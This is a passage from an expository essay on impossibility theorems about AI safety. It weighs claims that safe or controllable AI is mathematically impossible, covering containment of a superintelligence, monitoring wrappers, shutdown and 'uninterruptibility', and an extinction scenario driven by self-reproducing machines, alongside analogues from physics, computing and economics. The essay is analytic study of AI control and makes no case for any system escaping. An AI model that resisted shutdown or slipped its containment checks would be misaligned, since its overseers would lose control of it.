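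In the third paper, a forecaster predicts a series of outcomes but learns each one only after a delay, and the delays can grow without limit. The paper's negative result is that no method can guarantee the forecaster will do nearly as well as the best of a given set of experts. One academic reviewer called this result trivial but new. If the delay for outcome *n* is *eⁿ* steps, then after a million steps the forecaster has seen only 13 outcomes. The same reviewer found gaps in the proof of the paper's main positive result. Another thought the setting was far too general to be useful, and estimated that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

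Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the self-reference paper as a notable exception. It gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the work was good, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. This makes the reviews weaker evidence against MIRI, but it is also hard for others to rely on research that only its producers have time to appreciate. A year later, an outstanding machine learning researcher gave a very positive review of logical induction, a newer MIRI result on probabilities for mathematical statements. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), that review was a large part of the reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, although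 Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance.

### Agents that nobody designed from the ground up

The advisers in 2016 strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI agents are trained neural networks, which makes this version of the charge stronger. Training changes a network's parameters to improve its performance, and the network doesn't have to approve each change or prove that the change is safe, so such an agent doesn't satisfy the assumptions behind the Löbian obstacle.

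MIRI had not predicted that companies would build the kind of agent the theorems describe. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasted this with what someone would build from the ground up with safety in mind. On this view, the theorems are about the agent we ought to build, so the fact that companies are building a different kind is no objection. But the theorems are then useful only if somebody is willing and able to build the safer kind, or if some of what they show also holds for trained networks.

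The second possibility is plausible. Steinhardt himself observed that almost any form of learning is a kind of self-modification, and Christiano replied that all of the work on the obstacle applied to more than explicit rewriting of code. Whatever kind of reasoning it uses, a trained network that helps design its successor also has to judge whether that successor will be trustworthy. In 2024 a group of researchers wrote that the theoretical debate over whether AIs will need goals that survive their own reflection was at something of an impasse. They proposed a specific way a language model's goals might fail to survive, and set out to investigate it experimentally. Such experiments could show whether the problem exists in trained networks, which no theorem about proof-based agents can do.

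### Tests for a strawman

Complaints like Steinhardt's have also been made about physics. In 2014 the philosopher Federico Laudisa objected to what he saw as an industry of proving what cannot exist in the quantum world. He argued that recent no-go results, including one about whether any theory could predict better than quantum mechanics, rest on controversial conditions. He thought physicists should first specify what kinds of things the theory is about, and then see which problems remain. Applied to agents, this would mean settling what kind of agent we expect before proving what it can't do. Dardashti's scheme suggests the reply that a controversial assumption is one more route to explore. But the reply works only if people who accept the theorem go on to question the assumption.

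One way to test the charge is to ask whether anybody held the assumption. Cauchy had assumed that one *n* would work everywhere, so Abel's counterexample refuted a view that someone held. In the exchange over the Löbian obstacle, nobody predicted that real AIs would act only on proofs. But Steinhardt himself suggested requiring a proof of safety for each change, as an obvious way to avoid the difficulty. Since even a critic found this strategy natural, it is useful to know where it fails.

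Another test is whether the proof would still work with a weaker assumption. The theorem about delayed forecasts doesn't need delays of *eⁿ*, which would make it look like a strawman. The paper's proof, as one of Open Philanthropy's advisers described it, groups the outcomes into longer and longer batches. All the outcomes in a batch are the same, and the forecaster sees none of them until the batch ends. Suppose that a coin toss sets each batch to 0 or 1, and that each batch is as long as all earlier batches combined. The forecaster can only guess, and is wrong half the time on average. An expert who always predicts the value of the latest batch is right throughout that batch and about half the time before it, and so is wrong only about a quarter of the time. No delay here is longer than the time that had already passed when the batch began. A similar test for the Löbian obstacle is whether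 it remains when agents reason with probabilities. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that similar arguments work against simple-minded ways of doing this, which leaves open whether they work against better ones.

It also matters whether existing tools already avoid the problem, and for delayed forecasts they do so only in part. One academic reviewer noted that known methods still work when delays grow without limit, provided they grow more slowly than the time elapsed, so the theorem applies roughly where those methods stop working. For the Löbian obstacle, an adviser suggested letting the agent improve some of its parts while the rest enforces fairly weak safety properties, or adding axioms that allow trust for any fixed number of generations. A designer who needs only a million generations would lose nothing by choosing the second option, but one who wants a single set of axioms to support unlimited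 improvement would still face the obstacle.

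## The claim that theorems prove safe AI impossible

Steinhardt and several of the 2016 reviewers thought that MIRI's theorems applied to too few real systems. A third view is that other theorems apply to every advanced AI and rule out making it safe. Most of the theorems cited for this view come from logic and computer science and are older than the field of AI safety. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs of these older theorems, so the disagreement is mainly about what follows from them.

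### Five classes of impossibility

The broadest collection is a survey by two computer scientists. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results and sort them into five classes:

- Deduction: no formal method settles every question of a certain kind. Turing's halting problem is an example.
- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, as with the robot that always takes the ferry.
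- Induction: a limited amount of experience fits many models of the world. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.
- Tradeoffs: the requirements conflict, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Intractability: a solution exists, but finding it takes more time or memory than anyone has.

Brcic and Yampolskiy consider the deductive results the most damaging for safety. They conclude that nobody can ever prove a 100% guarantee of safety, partly because of the limits of deduction and partly because we don't know the axioms of the physical world that an AI would act in. But they say that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and that the open question is how high the probability must be. Much like Thornley, they value impossibility theorems as constraints that direct the search for a solution.

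Their point about physical axioms is correct, but it applies to bridges as well as to AI. Any proof about a real object depends on a description of that object and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts this dependence in *Provably Safe AI*, where he proposes building systems that could not cause harm without violating the laws of physics. He expects AI to transform formal verification, which automatically proves facts about code.

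The survey acknowledges the limits of its weaker entries, including Yampolskiy's own theorem that people cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. The proof relies on self-referential commands such as "Disobey this order", which an agent can obey only by disobeying it. The survey notes that the proof covers only control by commands that the agent takes literally, and that it applies equally well to controlling a human being, or oneself. We don't usually think that being unable to carry out such an order makes a person dangerous.

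### Testing whether a solution exists

In 2023, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued that researchers had assumed for two decades that the problem of controlling advanced AI has a solution, and that funders had spent tens of millions of dollars on that assumption. Many talented people have worked on problems that turned out to have no solution, such as building a perpetual motion machine. David Hilbert was still declaring that mathematicians would know the answer to every problem when Kurt Gödel already had his first incompleteness theorem. Ellen therefore wanted funders to spend a few million dollars on finding out whether control is possible, since building the AI and watching what happens isn't an acceptable test if failure means extinction.

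Ellen proposes to define "control", "general AI" and "stays safe", state the rules that any such system must obey, and look for a contradiction. General AI here means machinery that learns and that maintains and reproduces itself without people. It stays safe if the long-run probability that it causes human extinction remains below some fixed limit.

Ellen suggests that one might then prove that nobody can establish such a limit by any means, and also that extinction becomes certain given enough time. The argument for the second claim is based on a kind of natural selection. Some components will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help similar components survive and spread, and these will become more common. Machines tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people, so the planet would gradually drift towards conditions that suit machines and kill us. This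 could happen even if the AI never had extinction as a goal.

Either result would be much stronger than the survey's conclusion, because it would rule out probabilistic guarantees too. But Ellen gives definitions and reasons but no proof. Ellen also says the question is whether the control we can have exceeds the control we need, and showing that each step of control is imperfect doesn't answer it. An endless series of risks can still add up to a small total if the risks shrink fast enough, as in the exchange over self-modification. An impossibility proof would have to show that the risks can't shrink like this, or that harmful variants must spread faster than any control system could remove them.

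The case for investigating doesn't depend on the answer. Someone who expects a solution could still want to spend a small part of the budget looking for a proof that none exists, especially since a failed attempt at such a proof may lead to a method, as it did for Lynch.

### Rice's theorem

The survey derives two of its main safety results from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. One is that nobody can verify the behaviour of software in general, and the other is that nobody can contain a superintelligence by recognising harmful intentions in advance. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself, such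 as its length.

Suppose that a checker could always determine whether a program will, on some input, order the delivery robot to drive faster than 2 metres per second. We could then use the checker to find out whether any program *T* halts on any input *I*. We would write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result, and then orders a speed of 3 metres per second. If *T* halts, the new program breaks the speed limit. If *T* runs for ever, the new program never gives an order. Checking the new program would therefore show whether *T* halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every *T* and *I*, so the checker cannot exist.

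The same proof works for another property if a program that loops forever lacks it and some other program has it, or the reverse.

However, an engineer can easily write programs that keep to the speed limit. One way is to put a planning program, however complicated, inside a wrapper. If the planner outputs a speed above 2 metres per second, the wrapper changes it to 2. Otherwise, it passes the planner's output on unchanged. Every wrapped program keeps to the limit, and proving this doesn't require examining the planner.

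This is consistent with Rice's theorem. An algorithm that accepts wrapped programs and rejects all others never accepts an unsafe one, but it rejects some safe ones, so it doesn't decide the question for every program. The engineer doesn't lose any safe behaviour, because wrapping a planner that already keeps to the limit leaves all its orders unchanged. Rice's theorem limits our ability to recognise safe programs among arbitrary ones, but not which safe behaviours we can get from a program designed to allow a proof.

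The wrapper works because speed is easy to check. Nobody knows how to write a similar check for harm to people, and this is a much more serious obstacle than Rice's theorem. We could wrap any planner in such a check if we had one, but for now we can't even state exactly what we want to verify.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known application of this reasoning to AI. It defines a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Without the second condition, never letting the machine act would count as containing it.

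Their proof follows the same steps as the one above, with an explicit harmful operation in place of the order to speed. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that the machine can simulate any program, that it takes inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every case of the containment problem.

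Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and use their phones every day without worrying that an app will start a nuclear war. They doubt that we can count on the same practical safety with a superintelligence, and say that even in the best case we would have to accept some small rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. But these errors can all be on the cautious side. The algorithm that accepts only wrapped programs often rejects safe programs but never accepts one that breaks the speed limit.

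After the paper attracted press coverage, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER compares the theorem with the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, which doesn't prevent anyone from proving Pythagoras' theorem. It mainly objects to the added assumption, arguing that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. A person with paper and pencil can in principle carry out any program too, but people choose what to calculate for reasons. CSER doesn't suggest that the effects of a complex AI would be easy to predict, and it considers unintended consequences a major risk.

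Even if the planner inside the wrapper can simulate any program, the robot never exceeds 2 metres per second. So the ability to run arbitrary programs is a problem only if their results can trigger the harmful operation without passing a check.

Alfonseca and colleagues respond to such proposals by saying that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. It is hard to imagine a simple filter for advice about epidemics. But this argument is about the difficulty of defining and detecting harm, and it would be just as strong if the halting problem were decidable.

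### Machines that halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem and conclude that we should stop trying to verify arbitrary AIs. They want engineers to start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

Melo and colleagues assume that we already have a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always halts. If every input is *L* bits long, we can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge check each output. This makes alignment decidable, but the test is impractical because even inputs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, give roughly 10³⁰¹ cases. They therefore suggest a wrapper that runs the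 judge on each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one.

The guarantee can fail when people run the network in a loop, as they do when they turn a language model into an agent. The loop may never end, and then there may be no final output for the judge to assess. The proposed remedy is to force the system into a final state, for example with a counter that limits the number of steps.

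Melo, Máximo and colleagues published the argument in a journal the following year, as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The title overstates the result, because halting alone does not make alignment decidable. For example, suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs *T* for *n* steps, and orders 3 metres per second if *T* has finished by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it keeps to the speed limit on all inputs only if *T* never halts. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every program of this kind, whether it always keeps to the limit. The exhaustive check works because the network halts and its inputs have a fixed size.

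Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. In the 2024 version, they add that guaranteed halting makes it possible to check alignment but does not guarantee it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably at once. Any method must give up at least one of the three, as engineers already do in different situations. The check on the robot's battery was infallible and quick but incomplete, because it rejected some safe procedures. Running a network on all 2ᴸ inputs is infallible and complete but intractable, while ordinary testing is tractable but fallible.

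### How much the definitions assume

Some recent results do not depend on Rice's theorem, and their strength lies mostly in their definitions. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI system. The argument uses information theory. Let *O* be the truth about whether a situation is harmful, and let *S* be the information in the system's specification. The entropy *H(O)* measures how uncertain we are about *O* to begin with, and *H(O|S)* measures how uncertain we remain once we know *S*. The difference is the information that the specification gives us about harm:

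$$I(O;S)=H(O)-H(O\mid S)$$

Young's theorem is that *I(O;S)* is always less than *H(O)* when harm (*O*) is "external" to the specification (*S*). Since *I(O;S)* = *H(O)* − *H(O|S)*, this means that *H(O|S)* is greater than zero, or that the specification leaves something about harm undetermined. But the proof assumes this conclusion, because it starts from the premise that *O* is external and so contains information that the specification lacks.

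The premise is also false if "external" just means that something outside the system determines what is harmful. Suppose the bridge keeper tosses a coin to decide whether robots may cross. Before the toss, *H(O)* is 1 bit. If the keeper then sends the robot the result, the robot's specification completely captures this external decision, and *H(O|S)* is 0.

A later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), adds the condition that the concept is ambiguous or depends on context, and expresses this as *H(O)* > 0. The coin toss also meets that condition, although nothing about it is ambiguous, because entropy measures uncertainty rather than vagueness. The paper derives its result partly from the data processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information about its source. The inequality shows that *I(O;S)* is at most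 *H(O)*, but not that it must be smaller.

Young's informal argument is better than the theorem. Doctors have tried to avoid doing harm for more than two thousand years, and they still disagree about whether some treatments are harmful. That makes it doubtful that anyone will soon write a complete specification for an AI that operates in every area of life, and there may be no single correct answer for it to capture. The later paper says more cautiously that complete specification "may be impossible". It proposes hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does, and these would be useful even if the theorem were false.

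*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a more substantial result, but it too uses strong definitions. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI.

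Turing's program *P*, which does the opposite of any prediction about whether it halts, shows how these can conflict. Suppose *P* gets the prediction from this system, halts if the answer is "never", and otherwise runs forever. Both "halts" and "never" would be false answers, so a safe system must decline to answer, and *P* never halts. A person who trusts the system can work this out, and can therefore solve a problem that the system cannot.

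Few people would think worse of an AI for declining to answer a question about *P*. The conflict arises because the definition of AGI requires it to match people on every task. Another version of the paper replaces "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which makes the theorem seem much less like a proof that safe AI is impossible.

A title can also suggest a stronger result than the paper contains. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) study a game in which an AI gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can read. Their main result is a tradeoff, in which advice that helps the defender may also help the attacker. For example, a public warning about a software flaw helps the people who maintain the software but may also help people who want to break in. They also consider whether the AI could shape its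 information so that only the defender benefits, and how designers can use the results to build safer systems.

### From theorem to headline

In early October 2026, a Ukrainian news site published a Russian-language report headlined *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("Impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI proved mathematically"). The report credits a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but describes no new theorem. The only result in the report that fits this attribution is Rice's theorem, which appeared in that journal in 1953. The report states the theorem fairly accurately, as a limit on programs that analyse arbitrary code. It then concludes that nobody can prove that an AI will always behave safely, which doesn't follow, as the wrapped robot shows.

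The report's other "barrier" is the time it takes to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Twenty cities have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which would take a computer 77 years to try, and 30 cities would take 8.4 quadrillion years. The report says that both barriers would remain even with unlimited computing power, but this one would not. The figures also apply only to trying every route. A method from 1962 that stores the best partial routes needs roughly *n*²2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. For 30 cities that is about 10¹² steps, which would take about 15 minutes at the speed the report assumes. The report's figures therefore show that one method is slow, as they did for sorting names by generating every possible order, but they don't set a lower bound on the time needed to solve the problem.

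A month earlier, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), or "The limit of superintelligence", had claimed that a century-old formula disproves the main myth about AI. InternetUA took the story from RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from the science site Futura. The formula is Turing's 1936 result, which does refute the idea that a machine could solve every problem. But InternetUA says that it also refutes the "technological singularity", the idea that self-improving machines will rapidly far exceed human abilities. An AI could greatly surpass us without solving the halting problem for every program, since we can't do that either. InternetUA also says that no AI can fully check another AI, but Rice's theorem shows only that no AI can check every other program.

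Such claims also appear outside newspapers. A King's College London press release, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), reports an argument that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. The paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But an unpredictable system can still meet a requirement. We can be sure that the wrapped robot will stay below 2 metres per second even if nobody can predict which route it will take.

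On the Effective Altruism Forum, the post *The Verification Gap* cites Rice and a 2025 paper by Melo and colleagues as evidence that absolute control and universal verification are impossible. The post is right about universal verification, but the 2025 paper argues that we can still build AIs with guaranteed alignment. The post also says that an effective safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees, and cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this theorem covers only optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. The robot's wrapper, for example, is good enough even though it is far simpler than the planner.

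### Unsolved problems listed as impossible

The opposite mistake is to cite an open problem as though someone had proved it insoluble. The 2021 survey comes close to this when it includes "uninterruptibility", the claim that under certain conditions nobody can turn off an intelligent agent, in its table of impossibility theorems. The same table marks the claim as unproved and open except under limited assumptions, and the text says researchers have found both possibilities and impossibilities. One of the works it cites for this entry, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is about making learning agents safely interruptible. A reader who looks only at the names in the table would wrongly conclude that uninterruptibility had been proved. Thornley's theorems about shutdown likewise apply only to agents that meet his conditions.

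Young's paper of January 2025 treats the Löbian obstacle in a similar way. Young conjectures that an agent cannot fully trust its own criteria for alignment if the concepts in them are ambiguous. After an argument that combines Löb's theorem with the ambiguity of words like "harm", Young treats the conjecture as established and says the argument shows why an agent cannot verify its own alignment. But Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove within a formal system, and Young doesn't show that the same limit applies to an agent that gathers evidence about whether it has understood people correctly.

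Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the obstacle makes safe AI impossible, and their 2013 draft included partial ways around it. In 2006, Yudkowsky had already described what a real impossibility proof would have to show. In one version, it would show that no AI can modify or copy itself many times and still be known to have a stable way of making decisions and a low total chance of failure. Neither Löb's theorem nor Young's argument involves a total chance of failure.

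In 2022 Yudkowsky, by then far more pessimistic, published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He added that he wasn't claiming anything was impossible in principle, only that people were not on course to solve the problems in time. Ellen contrasts this with a more hopeful remark from 2008, and asks whether researchers have mainly been discovering further problems. They may have been, but that is evidence about how hard the task is and how long it might take. Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that controlling advanced AI is possible. Nobody had published a proof that it is impossible either.

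### Which claims have which status

The table below separates the claims by what their supporters have established. Ellen's hypothesis about extinction belongs in the last row. Moving it up would require exact definitions, premises that are true of real machines, and a proof that no control system could keep the total risk below the limit. Even then, it would be an impossibility under assumptions, because it would apply only to machines that maintain and reproduce themselves without people.

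| Status | What it means | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible for every system | The requirement contradicts itself | Obeying every order, including "disobey this order" | An error in the proof, or a hidden assumption that some system could violate |
| Impossible under assumptions | The requirements conflict if the stated assumptions and definitions hold | Never making a false claim, having people's trust and matching people on every task (Panigrahy and Sharan) | A proof without the assumptions would make it more general; a useful system that violates one of them would be a way around |
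| Undecidable in general | No single algorithm gives the right answer for every program | Whether a program will ever harm people (Alfonseca and colleagues) | A proof for a restricted class of programs settles it for that class; a proof that no useful AI can belong to any such class would make verified safety impossible under assumptions |
| Unsolved | Nobody has a solution or a proof that there is none | Specifying harm completely; keeping the total risk low through unlimited self-modification | A working method would solve it; a valid impossibility proof would move it to one of the first two rows |

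## Where the views part, and what negative results did in other fields

Some people value negative results about agents, some think the results attack strawmen, and some think they rule out safe AI. All three groups mostly accept the same proofs. They disagree on four other questions:

1. Do the theorem's assumptions fit agents that someone would build or want? Anyone who concludes that safe AI is impossible needs the assumptions to fit every advanced AI. The strawman charge is that they fit almost none. Defenders can accept a model that nobody will build, provided that researchers had been relying on one of its assumptions.
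2. Did the theorem cause later work, or did that work come independently? If the useful ideas came from people who paid no attention to the theorem, it is hard to defend as a guide to research.
3. What did the way around cost? If it cost little, the theorem never showed that the goal was out of reach. If designers had to give up most of what makes an agent useful, the pessimists were nearly right.
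4. Does the way around hold in systems that people actually train? A construction on paper can answer a theorem on paper and make no difference to real AI.

Theorems about agents are too recent for us to know much about their long-term effects. Older theorems in physics, economics and computing give us evidence about what such results lead to and what people give up to get around them. To test fairly whether a theorem guided the way around it, we can ask whether the people who found that way knew the theorem and set out to change one of its assumptions.

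### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics predicts only probabilities for most measurements. A hidden-variable theory adds facts about each particle that determine the results in advance, so the probabilities reflect our ignorance of those facts. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no such theory could agree with quantum mechanics.

Von Neumann assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages, even if no single experiment can measure all three. This is true of the averages in quantum mechanics. But Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, pointed out that von Neumann also required it of states in which the hidden facts are fixed. In such a state, each measurement has only one possible result, so the "average" is that result.

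Bell (1982), in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, gives an example. An electron's spin in any direction always comes out as +1/2 or −1/2. In quantum mechanics, the spin along the diagonal between the *x* and *y* directions is the sum of the *x* and *y* spins divided by √2. If individual results had to obey this rule, we would have

$$\pm\tfrac12=\frac{\pm\tfrac12\pm\tfrac12}{\sqrt2},$$

but the right-hand side can only be 0 or about ±0.71.

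The averages obey the rule. Suppose we prepare electrons so that the diagonal spin is always +1/2. The *x* and *y* spins then each come out positive about 85% of the time, for an average of 0.354. The rule gives (0.354 + 0.354)/√2 = 0.5, as it should. We can get the same averages from hidden variables by giving each electron a random number between 0 and 1 and making its *x* spin positive if the number is below 0.85. For other directions, we replace 0.85 with the right probability. Bell's 1966 paper uses simple models of this kind, which Bell didn't offer as serious physics, to show that von Neumann's conclusion depends on his assumption.

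The philosopher Grete Hermann had made the same objection in 1935. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, quote her argument that the addition rule might fail for a group of particles picked out by some new feature. Assuming that the rule holds for every such group means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove. But according to *Grete Hermann* (2008), people kept citing the proof widely. Bell first learned of the proof from a book by Max Born and set the question aside.

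Bell changed his mind because of a counterexample. In 1952, he wrote, he "saw the impossible done" when David Bohm published a theory in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. *Hidden Variables* (2024) credits Bohm's theory with prompting a burst of papers criticising von Neumann. Bohm had discussed von Neumann's proof, but Bell found his explanation of its error unclear or inaccurate. Louis de Broglie had proposed the essential idea of Bohm's theory in 1927, five years before the proof. The theorem therefore didn't lead anyone to the way around it, and it probably delayed some people, including Bell.

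Bohm's theory faced other obstacles too. The American Physical Society's *November 1964* describes how followers of Niels Bohr dismissed it as superfluous because it made the same predictions as the existing theory. Albert Einstein rejected it because it was nonlocal, meaning that distant events could affect a particle directly. Bell wondered whether every hidden-variable theory had to be nonlocal, and in 1964 he proved a much better theorem, which implies that it must be under fairly weak assumptions.

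Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks still defend von Neumann. They argue that he used the addition rule to define the sum of quantities that nobody can measure together, and a definition can't be false. Mermin and Schack reply that another of his assumptions already defines the sum, so the rule is an additional claim that one can drop. Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), also distinguishes Hermann's criticism from Bell's. Bell suggested that von Neumann had overlooked that individual measurement results don't add in this way, whereas Hermann noted that von Neumann himself gave an example of this.

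### Supersymmetry

In the 1960s, physicists hoped to combine two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries involve space and time, such as rotating a whole experiment. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another, such as protons for neutrons, which respond alike to the strong nuclear force. A theory can easily have both kinds without either affecting the other. A closer combination might have put particles with different spins into one family and explained why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses.

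In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five conditions, spacetime symmetries and internal symmetries can only be combined as a direct product, in which neither kind acts on the other. According to Dardashti, this ended much of the discussion about combining them. Physicists knew of problems with some of the conditions but didn't try to weaken them.

Coleman and Mandula did not list the condition that turned out to matter, which was that they described symmetries with Lie algebras. In a Lie algebra, two operations *A* and *B* combine as *AB* − *BA*. In the more general graded Lie algebras, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s, some pairs combine as *AB* + *BA* instead. This allows a closer combination of symmetries, which physicists now call supersymmetry.

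Three groups discovered supersymmetry independently. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman published first, in 1971, followed by Dmitry Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in 1972, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino in 1974. Volkov and Akulov were trying to describe the neutrino, while Wess and Zumino were extending a two-dimensional model from string theory. Dardashti reports that none of the groups was trying to combine internal and external symmetries or realised it was using graded Lie algebras, and that none of their first papers cited Coleman and Mandula. Wess and Zumino noted in a footnote to a later paper that their model seemed to violate the Coleman-Mandula theorem.

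This is the best example in physics for anyone who doubts that negative results guide research. The theorem did become useful later, in 1975, when Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius redid the analysis with graded Lie algebras and showed that supersymmetry is essentially the only additional possibility. But experiments have not found any of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts, so a mathematically sound way around a theorem may not describe the world.

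### Agreement among unreliable computers

Suppose several computers must agree on whether to approve a payment, and some of them may crash. University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* lists three requirements. Every working computer must eventually decide, all must decide the same way, and one of them must have proposed the value they choose. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic method can guarantee all three if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. The others can't tell whether a silent computer has crashed or is slow.

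The proof begins by listing possible sets of starting votes, from all "no" to all "yes", changing one computer's vote at a time. The outcome must be "no" at one end of the list and "yes" at the other. If every set of votes had a fixed outcome, the outcome would have to switch between two neighbouring sets. But if the computer whose vote differs crashes before it sends anything, the others receive the same messages in both cases and must decide the same way. So for at least one set of starting votes, either outcome is possible. The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky order of messages can keep the computers undecided for ever.

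According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the theorem settled a dispute that had gone on for five to ten years. The first way around it came quickly, in 1983, when Michael Ben-Or presented a randomized method as an explicit response to the theorem. (The response can appear to predate the theorem because Fischer and colleagues did not publish the journal version until 1985.) In Ben-Or's method, a computer that sees no clear majority tosses a coin to choose its next vote. If five computers all toss coins, the chance that they match is 1/16 in each round, so the chance that they never agree is zero. With 20 computers, the chance per round is only 1 in 524,288. Later methods needed fewer rounds because they let the computers share a coin.

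Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer changed the assumption about timing. Their methods, first presented in 1984, never let working computers disagree, and are sure to reach a decision once the network starts delivering messages within some time limit. Many databases now rely on methods that make the same compromise: they may stall when the network behaves badly, but they don't give conflicting answers. In this case the theorem clearly guided the search for a way around it, and the stalling was usually tolerable.

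### Comparing people's welfare

Arrow's theorem about voting also guided later work, though more slowly. Arrow's procedures could use only each person's ranking of the options. Amartya Sen's response, in a book of 1970, was to ask what further information would help. The three voters whose majority preferences form a cycle show why the answer isn't simply strength of feeling. Suppose we could score how well off each option would leave each of them:

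| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 21 | 12 |

B has the highest total and is also the best option for whoever ends up worst off. But if we can't compare one person's welfare with another's, we could just as well multiply all the first voter's scores by ten. The totals would then be 98, 93 and 21, and A would win. Sen proved that knowing how strongly people feel doesn't let us avoid Arrow's conclusion unless we can also make some comparisons between people. Many economists of Arrow's time considered such comparisons unscientific.

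Duncan Black published one escape from Arrow's theorem, his result about options that lie along a line, in 1948, three years before Arrow's book. But Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, argue that Arrow's theorem matters mainly because of how it guided social choice theory. They compare its assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. Arrow showed that one setting doesn't open the lock, and others then tried changing different assumptions, though few of them gave up on fair procedures.

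Freeborn and colleagues use the example of the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan for an oil and gas lease in Shoshone National Forest with the help of companies, local industries and government units. They suggest that the plans had a natural order, so majority voting would produce a winner if the number of voters were odd, though Black's result also requires the voters' preferences to fit that order. Their stronger point is that the Forest Service needed a plan that people would accept as fair, and a procedure can achieve this without meeting all of Arrow's conditions.

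### Perceptrons

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved limits on an early type of neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. The simplest case has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. We want it to switch on only when exactly one input is 1. It must stay off when both are 0, so *t* is at least 0. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both greater than *t*. But then their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the network also switches on when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert also proved more general results about networks that first compute features of the input. For example, such a network can tell whether an odd number of inputs are 1 only if at least one feature depends on all of them.

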